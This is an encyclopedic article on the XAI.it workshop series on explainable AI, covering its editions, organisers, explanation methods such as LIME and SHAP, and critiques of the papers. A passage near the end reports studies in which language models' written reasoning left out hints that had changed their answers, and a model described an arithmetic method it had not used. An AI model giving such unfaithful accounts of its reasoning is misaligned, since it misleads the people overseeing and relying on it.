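# XAI.it, the Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence

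## What XAI.it is and how it began, 2020 and 2021

XAI.it, the Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, is a small research meeting on explainable AI (XAI), the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It takes place alongside the conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, and both the association and its conference are called AIxIA. APICe's *19th International Conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a page on a University of Bologna research site, describes the association as a non-profit scientific society that dates from 1988 and promotes research, teaching and public awareness of AI. The workshop ran five times between 2020 and 2024, and no later edition is known. Each edition accepted roughly six to eleven papers, which the organisers published in CEUR-WS, an open-access online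 series of workshop proceedings.

### The founding question

Cataldo Musto, a computer scientist at the University of Bari, sent the first call for papers to an academic mailing list in July 2020. In *Call for Papers*, Musto (2020) argued that people could easily interpret the earliest AI systems, whereas deep neural networks get their good results from a huge number of layers and parameters that nobody can follow. Such a network is a black-box model, meaning that the route from input to output is too complex for people to trace or its owner keeps it hidden. Musto added that the usual evaluation metrics make the problem worse because they reward accuracy but not transparency. Meanwhile, these systems had spread into medicine, finance and legal decisions. Musto cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as grounds for a right to transparent methods, and also cited a research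 programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

This led the workshop to ask how to deal with the conflict between "the need for effective intelligent systems and the right to transparency and interpretability", and it has kept that question ever since. Musto split the question into three research problems: how to design transparent models that still perform well, how to help people understand and trust AI systems, and how to evaluate transparency.

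The conflict is a premise of the call, but not everyone in the field accepts it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, simple models often predict about as well as opaque ones. If Rudin is right, a bank that uses a black box for loan decisions gives up transparency for little or no gain in accuracy. Musto's first research problem is compatible with that view, since its goal is models that are both accurate and transparent.

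The wording barely changed in later years. *Final CFP* (Musto, 2021) reused the question word for word. The prefaces to the first two volumes, *XAI.it 2020* (Musto and Semeraro, 2020) and *XAI.it 2021* (Musto and Semeraro, 2021), used "adaptive systems" where the call had "intelligent systems". *XAI.it 2022* (Musto, Guidotti and colleagues, 2022) used one version in the abstract and the other in the body. Only the fifth preface, *XAI.it 2024* (Polignano, Musto and colleagues, 2024), rewrote the sentence. It changed the "right" to transparency to an "imperative" and added large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and generate language, to the list of opaque systems.

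### Rules, counterfactuals and attributions

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns 800 euros a month and repays 300 euros a month on older debts. The bank could explain the refusal with the rule "refuse if income is at most 900 euros and repayments exceed 200." If the bank's whole model is a short list of such rules, it is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow it directly. If the model is a black box, an analyst might use a separate method to derive the rule from it after training. The rule is then a post hoc explanation, and its value depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the model does.

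A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change to get a different output. For example, the bank would grant the loan if the applicant's income were above 900. Applicants can act on this if they can raise their income. But this explanation leaves out the role of the debts, and several other counterfactuals may be equally true, such as one about repaying part of the old loans. Somebody therefore has to choose which one the applicant hears.

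Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Here, low income might account for more than half of the refusal and existing debt for the rest. All of these statements are local explanations because they concern one applicant, not the model as a whole.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is one of the best-known ways to compute an attribution. It needs no access to the inside of the model. For the refused loan it would work like this:

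1. Generate many variants of the application by changing income and repayments at random.
2. Run the bank's model on every variant and record its score.
3. Give each variant a weight according to its closeness to the real application, so that near neighbours count most.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a linear one: score ≈ b + w₁ × income + w₂ × repayments.
5. Read w₁ and w₂ as the explanation.

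LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f is the bank's model, π(z) is the weight of variant z and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. On images, it switches regions of the picture on and off instead of changing numbers. The explanation describes g, which resembles f only near the application being explained. Because the variants are random, two runs can produce different weights in g for the same applicant.

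SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, starts from a problem in game theory that Lloyd Shapley solved in 1953: how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who contributed to it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a set N of n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

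Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do across the bank's customers. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when feature i becomes known after the features in S. The first bracket is the weight used to average that change over every order in which the features could become known.

Two features are enough to see it work. Let the model's output be a score between 0 and 1, with refusal below 0.5, and take these invented values: 0.60 for the average customer, 0.40 with only the applicant's income known, 0.50 with only the repayments known, and 0.20 with both. For two features each weight equals ½, so

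φ(income) = ½ (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.25

φ(repayments) = ½ (0.50 − 0.60) + ½ (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.15

The shares add up to −0.40, exactly the difference between this applicant's 0.20 and the average of 0.60. LIME's weights are not guaranteed to add up this way. The number of averages required grows from four for two features to more than a billion for thirty, so SHAP software has to approximate or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. The applicant still cannot tell from a share of −0.25 for income that any income above 900 euros would be enough.

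### Editions and organisers

| Year | Date | Place | CEUR-WS volume | Editors | Invited speaker, where named | Papers, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25–26 November | Online | 2742 | Musto, Magazzeni, Ruggieri, Semeraro | – | – |
| 2021 | 29–30 November | Online | 3014 | Musto, Guidotti, Monreale, Semeraro | – | – |
| 2022 | 30 November | Udine | 3277 | Musto, Guidotti, Monreale, Semeraro | Pasquale Minervini | 11 accepted, 9 of them in the proceedings |
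| 2023 | 8 November | Rome | 3518 | Musto, Guidotti, Monreale, Purificato, Semeraro | Giovanni Stilo | – |
| 2024 | 26–27 November | Bolzano | 3839 | Polignano, Musto, Pellungrini, Purificato, Semeraro, Setzu | – (keynote on XAI and LLMs) | 6 accepted from 8 submissions, plus a position paper by the organisers |

Records disagree on where the first two workshops were held and on the dates of the second. Musto's 2021 call named Milan, but the title page of CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the 2nd Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives "Online Event" and the dates 1–3 December. Those are the dates of the main conference. AIxIA (2021) scheduled the workshops online for the two days before it, and Underline's *AIxIA 2021* (2021), part of a video archive of the event, lists an XAI.it talk under 30 November. APICe's *XAI.it 2020* (2020) gives Milan as the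 venue for the first edition, but that edition was also online, according to CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Proceedings of the Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and Musto's original call.

The series index in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI.it)*, omits the 2021 edition, which was published as volume 3014. Including that edition, there have been five. For 2024, the index is more precise than the preface. It lists the workshop on 26–27 November, while the preface gives the dates of the whole conference, 25–28 November.

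Musto and Giovanni Semeraro, both from Bari, have edited every volume. Their co-editors in 2020 were Daniele Magazzeni of J.P. Morgan AI Research in London and Salvatore Ruggieri of the University of Pisa. Riccardo Guidotti and Anna Monreale, also of Pisa, replaced them from 2021 to 2023. Erasmo Purificato, then at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, joined for the fourth edition, according to the title page of *Proceedings of the 4th Italian Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2023). By 2024 Purificato had moved to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Marco Polignano of Bari had joined the team, along with Roberto Pellungrini and Mattia Setzu, who both work in Pisa.

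Most of the new organisers had first served on the programme committee, which reviews submissions. Guidotti and Polignano were on it from the first call, and Monreale was listed by the final call of September 2020. Purificato and Setzu reviewed for the 2022 edition. Ruggieri moved from organising to reviewing, and was still a reviewer in 2024.

The two universities began working on explanation from different research areas. The Bari group works on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products. Before the workshop began, its researchers had built a generator of natural-language explanations for recommendations and tested it with 680 people, on films, books and music. *Workshop on Explainable User Models and Personalized Systems (ExUM 2020)*, which Musto, Polignano and Semeraro wrote with Dutch and German colleagues, describes another workshop on systems that adapt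 to their users (Musto, Tintarev and colleagues, 2020). This background shows in the prefaces, where Musto and Semeraro use "recommendation accuracy" as their example of the effectiveness that researchers pursue at the expense of transparency.

Researchers in Pisa mainly study automated decisions about people. In 2018, Guidotti, Monreale, Ruggieri and colleagues proposed LORE, which explains a single black-box decision with a rule and a set of counterfactuals, as in the loan example. Monreale also took part in a European research project named XAI. Its publications, listed on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, include a user study of how explanations affect how people take advice from clinical decision-support systems. In another of the project's publications, Francesca Naretto, Monreale and Fosca Giannotti evaluated how far explanation methods expose private data.

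### The first papers

For the 2020 edition, authors could submit papers of up to twelve pages, or up to six for short and position papers. At least two committee members reviewed each submission, and speakers sent in videos of five to eight minutes. Musto (2020), in *FINAL CFP*, extended the deadline by two weeks, to 4 October, and told authors that to attend they would pay only the association's membership fee of 45 euros. The strongest papers could be revised and extended for a Springer volume, which has a section on explainable AI according to dblp's *19th AI\*IA 2020*. Workshop papers usually present work in progress, so their results should be given less weight.

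Several contributions to the first edition drew on logic and structured knowledge, the older, symbolic side of AI. Roberta Calegari of Bologna spoke about logic programming and argumentation, the formal study of how reasons support and defeat one another, as routes to explainable and ethical AI. In *SeXAI*, Donadello and Dragoni (2020) proposed a framework that connects a black-box model to concepts with defined meanings, so that the explanation can use terms its readers know. They tested the idea on image classification, where concepts that matched the training data gave better results than concepts they deduced from the network's output by logic alone.

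*Considerations for applying logical reasoning to explain neural network outputs* (Cau and Spano, 2020) is the paper most directly relevant to testing explanations, though it reported no new experiment. Cau and Spano asked what difference it makes whether an explanation uses inductive, deductive or abductive reasoning. In the loan example, a deductive explanation would start from the bank's rule and the applicant's income and conclude that the loan is refused. An inductive explanation would show a few similar applicants who were also refused and let the reader find the pattern. An abductive explanation would start from the refusal and infer its most plausible cause, the applicant's low income.

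Cau and Spano reviewed published examples for neural networks and found that researchers who compare explanation techniques in user tests mostly present them in abductive form, without intending to. They discuss whether this habit persists because abductive explanations balance ease of generation with effectiveness for the reader. They also convert one abductive explanation into the two other forms to see what each conversion requires. If their reading of the literature is right, the results of many user studies are harder to interpret. When people in a test prefer technique A to technique B, they may have seen both in only one style of reasoning, and their preference might change in another. Only an experiment that varied the style of reasoning could establish whether it does.

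*Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*, a 2021 paper by Apicella, Giugliano and two colleagues at the University of Naples Federico II, quantitatively compares its method with LIME. The method was designed to address a weakness of heat maps, the common form of attribution for images, in which every pixel receives a relevance score. A reader who sees a cloud of bright pixels still has to work out which object or part they belong to. The Naples method was designed to score parts that people recognise, such as a head or a wing, which the paper calls middle-level features. These parts would be nested, so that a reader could start with the head and then look at the beak.

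Their method begins with an algorithm that cuts the image into segments at several levels of detail. Every contour at a coarse level must reappear at the finer levels, so each large segment is the sum of the smaller ones inside it. Segment i at level k satisfies vᵢᵏ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼᵏ vⱼᵏ⁺¹, where αᵢⱼᵏ is 1 if the smaller segment j lies within i and 0 otherwise. The researchers then use these zeros and ones as the weights of a small neural network, with one layer for each level and a last layer for the pixels. Given an input of all ones, this network reproduces the original image.

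Apicella and colleagues place it in front of the classifier and apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the classifier's output and distributes it backwards through the layers according to each unit's contribution. Because the segments are units in the combined network, every segment at every level receives a score. The segments come from the image alone, whereas earlier methods took their visual concepts from the classifier under examination. They warn that an unreliable classifier could then supply false concepts for its own explanation.

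The experiment used VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, to classify pictures from a collection of 300 bird species and a collection of cars. The group used two or three levels of segments. For a bald eagle, the coarse level picked out the head, and the finer level the plumage of the head and the beak. For a flamingo, they picked out the body and then the S-shaped neck. However, the second most relevant segment in the flamingo picture was the sky, and the same was true for a pelican. VGG16 named both birds correctly, but apparently with some help from the background, which users could not tell from the correct answers alone. This suggests that it might do worse on a flamingo in a zoo enclosure.

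To compare fidelity, Apicella and colleagues replaced the segments with random noise one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranked most relevant, and tracked the probability VGG16 assigned to the original class. A faster fall means the explanation has better identified what the network relies on. They gave LIME the same segments instead of those from its usual algorithm, so that only the ranking differed. They judged their own explanations comparable to or better than LIME's "in most cases".

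That judgement rests on curves for individual pictures, without an average over the collection or a count of wins and losses, so readers cannot tell how large the advantage is or whether it would hold on other images. The noise test also measures only fidelity. The paper's main claim was that nested parts are easier for people to understand, but the experiment had no human participants.

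## The 2022 and 2023 editions: methods of explanation and whether they help people

The Naples experiment of 2021 tested how well explanations matched a classifier, but not whether people understood them. Papers at the next two editions addressed both questions. In Udine in 2022, one group compared popular explanation methods using the same tests, and another asked 135 people what they thought of counterfactuals. The 2023 edition in Rome included a logical definition of irrelevance and a review of research on what users need. The researchers judged explanations by their closeness to the model, their relevance, or their usefulness to people.

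Both programmes also covered other topics. Musto and colleagues list papers at Udine on brain signals and medical reports, and *Workshop Program* (2023) lists eight papers for Rome, including one on reconstructing MRI scans.

### Closeness to the model

Researchers often introduce a new explanation method together with a new metric, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, by Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, therefore applies the same tests to well-known methods. For tabular data, these are LIME, SHAP and DALEX, which produce feature attributions, and ANCHOR and LORE, which produce rules.

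They used three datasets: 48,842 records for predicting whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, 1,000 for credit risk in Germany, and 21,800 for the risk that a convicted person reoffends. They trained a logistic regression and two models that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost, on each dataset. They averaged each score over 50 test cases.

To measure fidelity, the researchers took the simple model behind an explanation, or built one from the explanation, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the black box. A score of 1 means it always did. To measure faithfulness, a related property, they removed features in the explanation's order of importance and checked whether the black box's performance fell accordingly. This score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

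Stability is about whether similar cases get similar explanations. For a case x with explanation e(x), the formula is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over cases x′ close to x

Suppose two loan applicants differ by ten euros of income but receive very different explanations. The top of the fraction is then large and the bottom small, so L is high, and a high L means low stability.

The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the nine combinations of dataset and model.

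| Method | Type of explanation | Fidelity | Faithfulness | L (low = stable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Attribution | 0.95–0.99 | 0.03–0.34 | 0.35–26.08 |
| SHAP | Attribution | 0.43–0.91 | 0.19–0.57 | 0.03–38.43 |
| DALEX | Attribution | 0.23–0.70 | 0.08–0.33 | 3.54–12.54 |
| ANCHOR | Rule | 0.22–0.99 | – | 6.51–123.7 |
| LORE | Rule | 0.81–0.98 | – | 21.76–756.7 |

Naretto and colleagues concluded that the rule-based methods perform best on tables, with high fidelity and stability, but their results do not support this. On stability, they treated a high L as good, although by their formula it is bad, and LORE had the highest L in eight of the nine combinations. Even with this corrected, comparing rules with attributions is doubtful, because the distance between two rules depends on how they are converted into numbers. On fidelity, LIME equalled or beat LORE in eight combinations and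 ANCHOR in seven.

For XGBoost on the income data, LIME also scored very differently on two measures of closeness, with a fidelity of 0.98 and a faithfulness of 0.03. The simple model reproduced nearly every decision, but its ranking of the features had almost no relation to what happened when the researchers removed them. Riccardo Guidotti, one of the workshop's editors, had pointed out in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* that fidelity measures only whether the explainer reaches the same decision, so the content of the explanation can still be wrong.

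The image tests covered eleven methods and used 100 images from each of three collections, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. One test resembled the Naples experiment but used blacked-out pixels instead of noise. In another, the group began with a blurred picture and restored the important pixels first. RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, did best overall, but no method was significantly better than the rest. RISE was slow, taking about 21 seconds for an ImageNet picture, compared with a quarter of a second for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals.

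Researchers have still not agreed on measures since the benchmark. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar where researchers and practitioners still saw a need for standardised metrics and worked on user experiments that others could reuse. Stefano Teso had been a reviewer for the Udine edition.

### Explaining what changed between two models

In Rome, Lorenzo Malandri and three colleagues presented MERLIN, a tool that explains how two models classify data differently. For example, a bank that retrains its loan model may want to know which applicants the new version treats differently, and why. MERLIN needs only the data and the labels that each model assigned, not the models themselves. According to the *MERLIN* page on PyPI, an index of Python software, the tool first fits an interpretable stand-in to each model, either a decision tree or a set of rules.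 It then compares the paths through the two stand-ins, where a path is a combination of conditions that leads to a class. Finally, it describes in plain language which paths the second model has added, dropped or kept.

The example on that page is about detecting whether an office is occupied from its light, temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide. One model handles the day and the other the night. The main difference concerns light, which MERLIN divides into four levels:

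| Light level | Day model | Night model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | Occupied | Occupied | Path kept |
| Second-highest quarter | Not enough to conclude "occupied" | Occupied | Path added |

A moderately bright room is normal at noon, but at midnight it probably means somebody has switched on a lamp. A manager can check this explanation against common sense without knowing anything about either model.

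The accuracy of the comparison depends on how closely the stand-ins match their models. If each stand-in disagreed with its model on 5% of records, the comparison could be wrong for up to 10% of them, and some apparent changes would come from the stand-ins' errors. MERLIN lets its user set aside test data to measure how closely they match.

A second example shows why such a tool is useful. After retraining, a classifier of online discussion posts began to assign the topic "atheism" to posts containing the word "bill", and stopped relying on "keith". Both are names of people who wrote posts in the collection, so the classifier had learned who was writing and would probably do worse on posts by other people.

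Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) evaluated MERLIN on a large set of benchmark datasets in *Model-contrastive explanations through symbolic reasoning*. The evidence from people comes from a user study of its predecessor, ContrXT, which handles only text. Seveso (2023) covers both ContrXT and the study in *Symbolic Reasoning for Contrastive Explanations*.

### Relevance

*Irrelevant Explanations*, a 2023 position paper by Colucci, Di Noia and colleagues, argues that irrelevance is easier to define than relevance, because what interests one person may be useless to another. It gives the example of someone who asks why a classifier labelled a photograph "dolphin" and is told "Because it swims," which is true but also applies to sharks.

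They describe the system by a logical theory T_S which, together with the input I, entails the result R. A second theory, Tₑ, contains what the recipient already knows. An explanation E is a series of statements, E₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₙ, all of them true of the system's behaviour on that input. It is irrelevant if it meets either of these conditions:

- **Context:** there is another input I′ with a different result R′, and E would explain R′ as well.
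- **Recipient:** Tₑ ⊨ Eᵢ for every i, meaning that the recipient already knew every statement.

For instance, a bank that refuses a loan with the words "you are over 40" tells the customer nothing new. If it adds that it rates customers over 40 as high-risk, the explanation becomes relevant to anyone who did not know that. The explanation can still include the customer's age, because it is part of the argument.

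The first condition seems stricter than intended. The paper's example of a relevant answer about the dolphin is "Because the tail fin is horizontal." But whales also have horizontal tail fins. If the classifier can also answer "whale", this explanation does not meet the definition, and neither does any other reason that narrows the possibilities without settling on one. A workable version would have to specify which alternatives an explanation should rule out, such as the one the user asked about.

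In the case study, Colucci and colleagues applied the idea to a tool that describes in words what a group of database entries have in common. They took public contracts released on 30 January 2019, had an algorithm sort them into groups, and used the tool to describe the smallest group. One line of the description gave the release date. To test that line, they can add a random contract from outside the group and compute the common features again. The date remains, so it does not distinguish the group and can be dropped from the description.

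Their second example was a description of two antibiotics, cefepime and ceftazidime. A physician does not need to read that antibiotics treat bacterial infections or that fever is a change in body temperature. If Tₑ includes a medical ontology, a formal record of concepts and their relations, a program can find and delete such lines. But an ontology only approximates what a particular physician knows, and the group did not ask any physicians whether they preferred the shorter text.

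*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) later tested a similar idea on people, using explanations of logic programs. Removing irrelevant details significantly reduced the time participants took to answer, while grouping details together significantly improved their accuracy. These results support pruning as a way to save effort, but favour grouping, which the Rome proposal did not include, as a way to improve understanding.

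### Usefulness to people

Counterfactuals are natural candidates for useful explanations because they describe changes that someone could try to make. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, which Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden presented in Udine, compared two ways of computing them. WachterCF, the original method, looks for the smallest change to the input that gives a different output. CARE also requires that the changed case resemble real ones and that related features change together. It lets the user set limits, which in this study kept gender and race fixed and allowed age only to increase.

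Of the 135 participants, 69 judged predictions about whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and 66 judged predictions about whether a student passes a course. Each participant read about a person called Charlie who had received the unfavourable prediction. They then answered questions about five suggestions from CARE, followed by the same questions about one suggestion from WachterCF. They used seven-point scales to rate how surprising the suggestions were, how well they explained what had to change, whether Charlie could realistically act on them, and whether they made sense. They also judged whether the number and variety of suggestions were right.

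Overall, CARE scored significantly better than WachterCF on all six questions, and 113 participants preferred it. The differences were all significant for the student predictions, but for the income predictions only the differences on the questions about number and variety were.

Spreitzer and colleagues trace part of this to age, which was often the only feature that WachterCF changed. For students it recommended being younger, which is impossible. For income it recommended being older, which participants may have found acceptable because it happens without effort.

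The study's design may also have contributed to CARE's success. Participants always saw CARE first, and it always offered five suggestions while WachterCF offered one. Some may have liked having more options, which would fit the income results, where only number and variety set the two methods apart. A fairer test would have both methods offer the same number of suggestions and would vary the order. The researchers kept the order fixed so that WachterCF could not influence the ratings of CARE, but they acknowledge that random order would have reduced bias.

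The participants were also a convenience sample, probably highly educated, and they judged a stranger's case. Their ratings show which suggestions look practical to people who don't have to carry them out. Asking people is still necessary, because more recent user research has found that the metrics developers commonly compute for counterfactuals poorly predict how people rate them, and that combining more metrics does not reliably help.

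Counterfactuals can also apply to graphs, which are networks of points and links. In a molecule, the points are atoms and the links are chemical bonds. In an invited talk in Rome, Giovanni Stilo defined a graph counterfactual as a new graph similar to the original for which the model gives a different outcome. If a model predicts that a molecule is toxic, for example, the counterfactual might be the same molecule with one bond changed, which the model predicts is safe. The change has to follow the rules of chemistry, or the new molecule cannot exist. In Udine, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues had proposed combining several explainers to find graph counterfactuals (*Ensemble approaches for Graph Counterfactual Explanations*). Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and Stilo (2025) later examined methods that learn to generate new graphs from training data, and found them especially useful for producing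 several counterfactuals for the same case.

The third Udine paper, *Tell Me Why It's Fake* (Purificato, Shahania and De Luca, 2022), describes an interface for a fake-news detector, designed for fact-checkers and content managers without technical training. The detector first checks simple features such as length, grammatical errors and word frequencies. If the result is uncertain, a second classifier uses sentiment, topic and similarity to text from known sources.

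A user pastes in a web address or some text and presses a button labelled "Revelio", named after a spell in the Harry Potter books. The result page shows the verdict and the system's confidence in it. It highlights sentences that count towards "real" or "fake", using a darker colour for those more similar to a known source. Beside the text, each main feature has one to three arrows showing how strongly it contributed. Further pages give SHAP values and let the user alter features to see whether the verdict changes.

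Purificato and colleagues left testing the interface with users for later. The paper's figures are for individual articles. The unfinished detector labelled a BBC article about the war in Ukraine "fake" with 78.33% confidence. One highlighted sentence included the words "what is happening in Ukraine is terrible", and the detector had marked it as strongly fake because a disinformation site had published a nearly identical sentence. The highlighting explains the verdict accurately but also shows how weak the evidence is, since honest reporters could write the same words. Some newer detectors use a language model to write explanations based on evidence, which could give fact-checkers something better to verify.

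In *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Suffian, Stepin and colleagues looked at how often researchers consider users. In May 2023 they searched four databases for papers published since 2018 and found 327 records. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 63, and they added 12 more from reference lists and colleagues' suggestions.

Among the 49 papers that applied, devised or evaluated explanations for a specific task, 37% combined feature scores with counterfactuals, 27% used only counterfactuals and 20% used only feature scores. Just under half of the 75 papers gathered some form of input from users, but the review lists only four that tested explanations in a real application, which usually involves experts in the field. Fifteen papers aimed to improve user satisfaction, and only three aimed to support users' future actions and informed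 decisions. The review selected papers for their interest in users, so the share of real-world tests in explainable AI as a whole is probably lower.

Suffian and colleagues concluded that explanations should adapt to the individual and that users should help shape them. Work on adapting explanations continues in healthcare, where Hummel (2025) began doctoral research on matching types of explanation to groups of users.

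### Plausible explanations that mislead

A common objection to post hoc explanations is that people may find them convincing when they should not. An explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may describe the model correctly but make a wrong output look well founded. In both cases, the person would have been better off seeing only the output and remaining somewhat skeptical of it.

The benchmark shows that the first danger is real. A user given LIME's explanation of an income prediction would see a list of weights from a method with 98% fidelity, and could not tell that the order of the list meant very little. User ratings don't protect against this. Spreitzer and colleagues counted it in an explanation's favour if it matched what participants already believed, partly because people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. That is a reasonable goal for communication,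 but as a measure of quality it would give a low score to the discovery that a classifier recognises atheism by the name "Keith", which is surprising and which its developers need to know.

The fake-news interface illustrates the second danger. Purificato and colleagues wanted it to increase trust, but trust helps only when the verdict is right. In one of their examples, the detector classified an article about the shooting of a Palestinian man as real with 78.3% confidence. They considered the article obviously fake, but give no evidence for that label. The explanation showed that the detector had relied on the article's structure and had classed its topic as health, probably because the text mentioned wounds. A fact-checker might notice the wrong topic and look further, but one in a hurry might accept the verdict because it came with a high score and a list of reasons.

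To find out which of these happens more often, researchers could show people a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts, with and without explanations, and count how often they accept the incorrect ones. None of the six papers did this. Related research on fact-checking gives little reason to expect large gains. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) found that the benefits of explanations were modest and that no single explanation suited everyone.

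## The 2024 edition on language models, and the series since then

By the time the workshop met in Bolzano in November 2024, LLMs could write a plausible explanation for almost any output, whether or not the explanation was true. Two of the four topics in the call for papers, "Trustable and Transparent LLMs" and "Justification Models in Generative AI", were new (XAI.it, 2024). The call did not define justification. In research on recommender systems, the Bari group's field, the word often means a text that gives good reasons for a suggestion, even if the algorithm made the suggestion for other reasons.

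The accepted papers changed less than the topics. Only two of the six dealt with language models. Another, by Dal Ronco and Purificato, used SHAP to explain its predictions of lithium-ion battery capacity.

### Explanations from a knowledge graph

According to the preface, the workshop would include a keynote on explainable AI in the era of LLMs. The only invited talk in the *Workshop Program* was on a somewhat different subject. Mirko Marras of the University of Cagliari spoke about generative models that produce recommendations from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. A model can generate a path from a film the user liked to its director, and then to another film by that director. It recommends the film at the end of the path and uses the path to explain why.

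Marras wanted these outputs to be faithful, meaning consistent with the underlying data. One way to ensure this is to let the model choose only links that exist in the graph, so that it cannot invent a director. But a path can consist entirely of true facts and still misdescribe how the system chose the film. If another program picked the film because it was popular and added the path afterwards, the path would only be a justification. Even when the path does produce the recommendation, why the model chose that path over thousands of others remains hidden in the network.

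### The organisers' position paper

In their position paper, Polignano and colleagues say that LLMs write far better than programs that build sentences from hand-written rules, which have limited abilities. But people can follow those programs, while nobody can trace how an LLM arrived at a sentence. Polignano and colleagues argue that LLMs lack true understanding of language because their knowledge consists of patterns in numerical weights, not symbols with defined meanings. In their view, an LLM treats all text alike, cannot separate fact from falsehood, and predicts likely words without any deliberate steps. They say this causes hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements.

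They discuss combining LLMs with symbolic systems as one remedy, as the researcher Walid Saba had proposed. The sentence "every student read a book" could mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a different one. A logical formula can express only one of these readings, which a person can then check.

The other remedy is self-checking. Polignano and colleagues describe a method from 2023, tested on medical questions, that has three loops:

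1. The model writes background information on the question, evaluates whether it is factual, and revises it if necessary.
2. The model answers from that background and revises any answer that is inconsistent with it.
3. The model checks that the answer addresses the question, and returns to an earlier loop if it does not.

Opacity and falsehood can occur separately, although they are closely connected in the argument. A fully transparent program will give a wrong answer if somebody entered a wrong fact. A reader can also find that an LLM's statement is false by looking it up, without knowing anything about the network.

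The remedies may make answers more accurate, but they explain little about how the model produced those answers. If one model both writes the background and evaluates it, an error it makes consistently can pass all three loops. People can inspect a symbolic system's formula, but if a neural network translated the user's sentence into that formula, they can't see how the network arrived at that interpretation.

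The claims about what LLMs cannot do date from 2024, and some now look wrong. Newer models work through long series of written steps before answering, often correct themselves along the way, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs work without deliberate steps. But the proofs do support the case for symbolic components, since software that checks proofs line by line has verified many of them.

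The reasoning steps a language model writes out do not fully solve the problem of opacity, because they can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

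Another Anthropic team traced the internal computation of a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another determined the last digit. When the team asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1, not the method it had used.

### What language models learn, and when

*An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, by Gjinika, Arici and colleagues at the University of Brescia, also looks inside language models. It uses probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of a sentence from a model's internal representation of it. If a probe succeeds, the representation contains information about that property.

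The group tested three models from Pythia, a public collection that includes copies of each model saved at 154 points during training. The three have 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The table shows the five tasks and the highest score the probes reached on the last layer of the smallest model.

| Task | What the probe must detect | Example | Highest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
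| Humor | A joke | "Is it OK to use my AM radio after noon?" | 7.5 |
| Coordinate structures | A badly formed sentence with "and" | "What has Melissa looked like paintings and Erin revealed?" | 4.8 |
| Passive | A verb that has no passive | "Deborah isn't laughed by this hospital." | 4.4 |
| Causative | A verb that cannot take an object | "Chad disappears the cart." | 2.9 |
| Mix | Any of four kinds of agreement error | "That teacher tour the hills." | 1.5 |

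Gjinika and colleagues scored the probes by compression because accuracy can mislead: with enough examples, a probe can learn to classify even random data. Compression also takes into account how many examples the probe needs. They trained a probe on 0.1% of the sentences and tested it on the next portion, then trained one on 0.2%, and so on up to the full set. For a task with two possible answers,

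compression = L / (|M₀| + Σ CEᵢ)

Here L is the number of training sentences, |M₀| is the size of the first portion, and CEᵢ is the total error, in bits, of the probe trained on portion i when it predicts the new sentences in the next portion. Guessing gives an error of one bit per sentence, so a useless probe scores about 1. With 4,000 sentences, a score of 8 means a total of 500 bits instead of 4,000. On coordinate structures, probes on all layers of the 160-million-parameter model were about 97.5% accurate, but their compression scores ranged from 2.1 to 10.

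The models acquired most of this information within the first 41 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in their training. The middle layers generally gave the best results. In the second half of training, the last layer's scores in the two smaller models fell on every task except Mix. The researchers suggest that this layer was specialising in its training task, which they call masked language modelling (filling in hidden words). Pythia models actually learn to predict the next word, but the suggestion could hold for that task too.

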